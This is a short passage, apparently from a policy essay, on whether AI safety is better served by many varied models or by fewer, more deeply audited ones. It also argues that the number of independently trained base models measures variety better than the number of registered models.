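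Which of these is worse depends on the harm. If the danger is that hospitals and banks all fail on the same day, a variety of models is safer. If a single flawed model could help someone start an epidemic, 20 models give that person more chances to find one, and fewer models with deeper audits are safer. Deeper audits might cut the chance of a missed flaw from 5% to 1%, which would strengthen the case for fewer models under either kind of harm.

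Variety also requires models that fail independently. Twenty derivatives of one base model may all inherit the same flaw, so an authority could have 20 models to inspect but little of the protection variety is supposed to provide. The number of separately trained base models is therefore a better measure of variety than the number of registered models.
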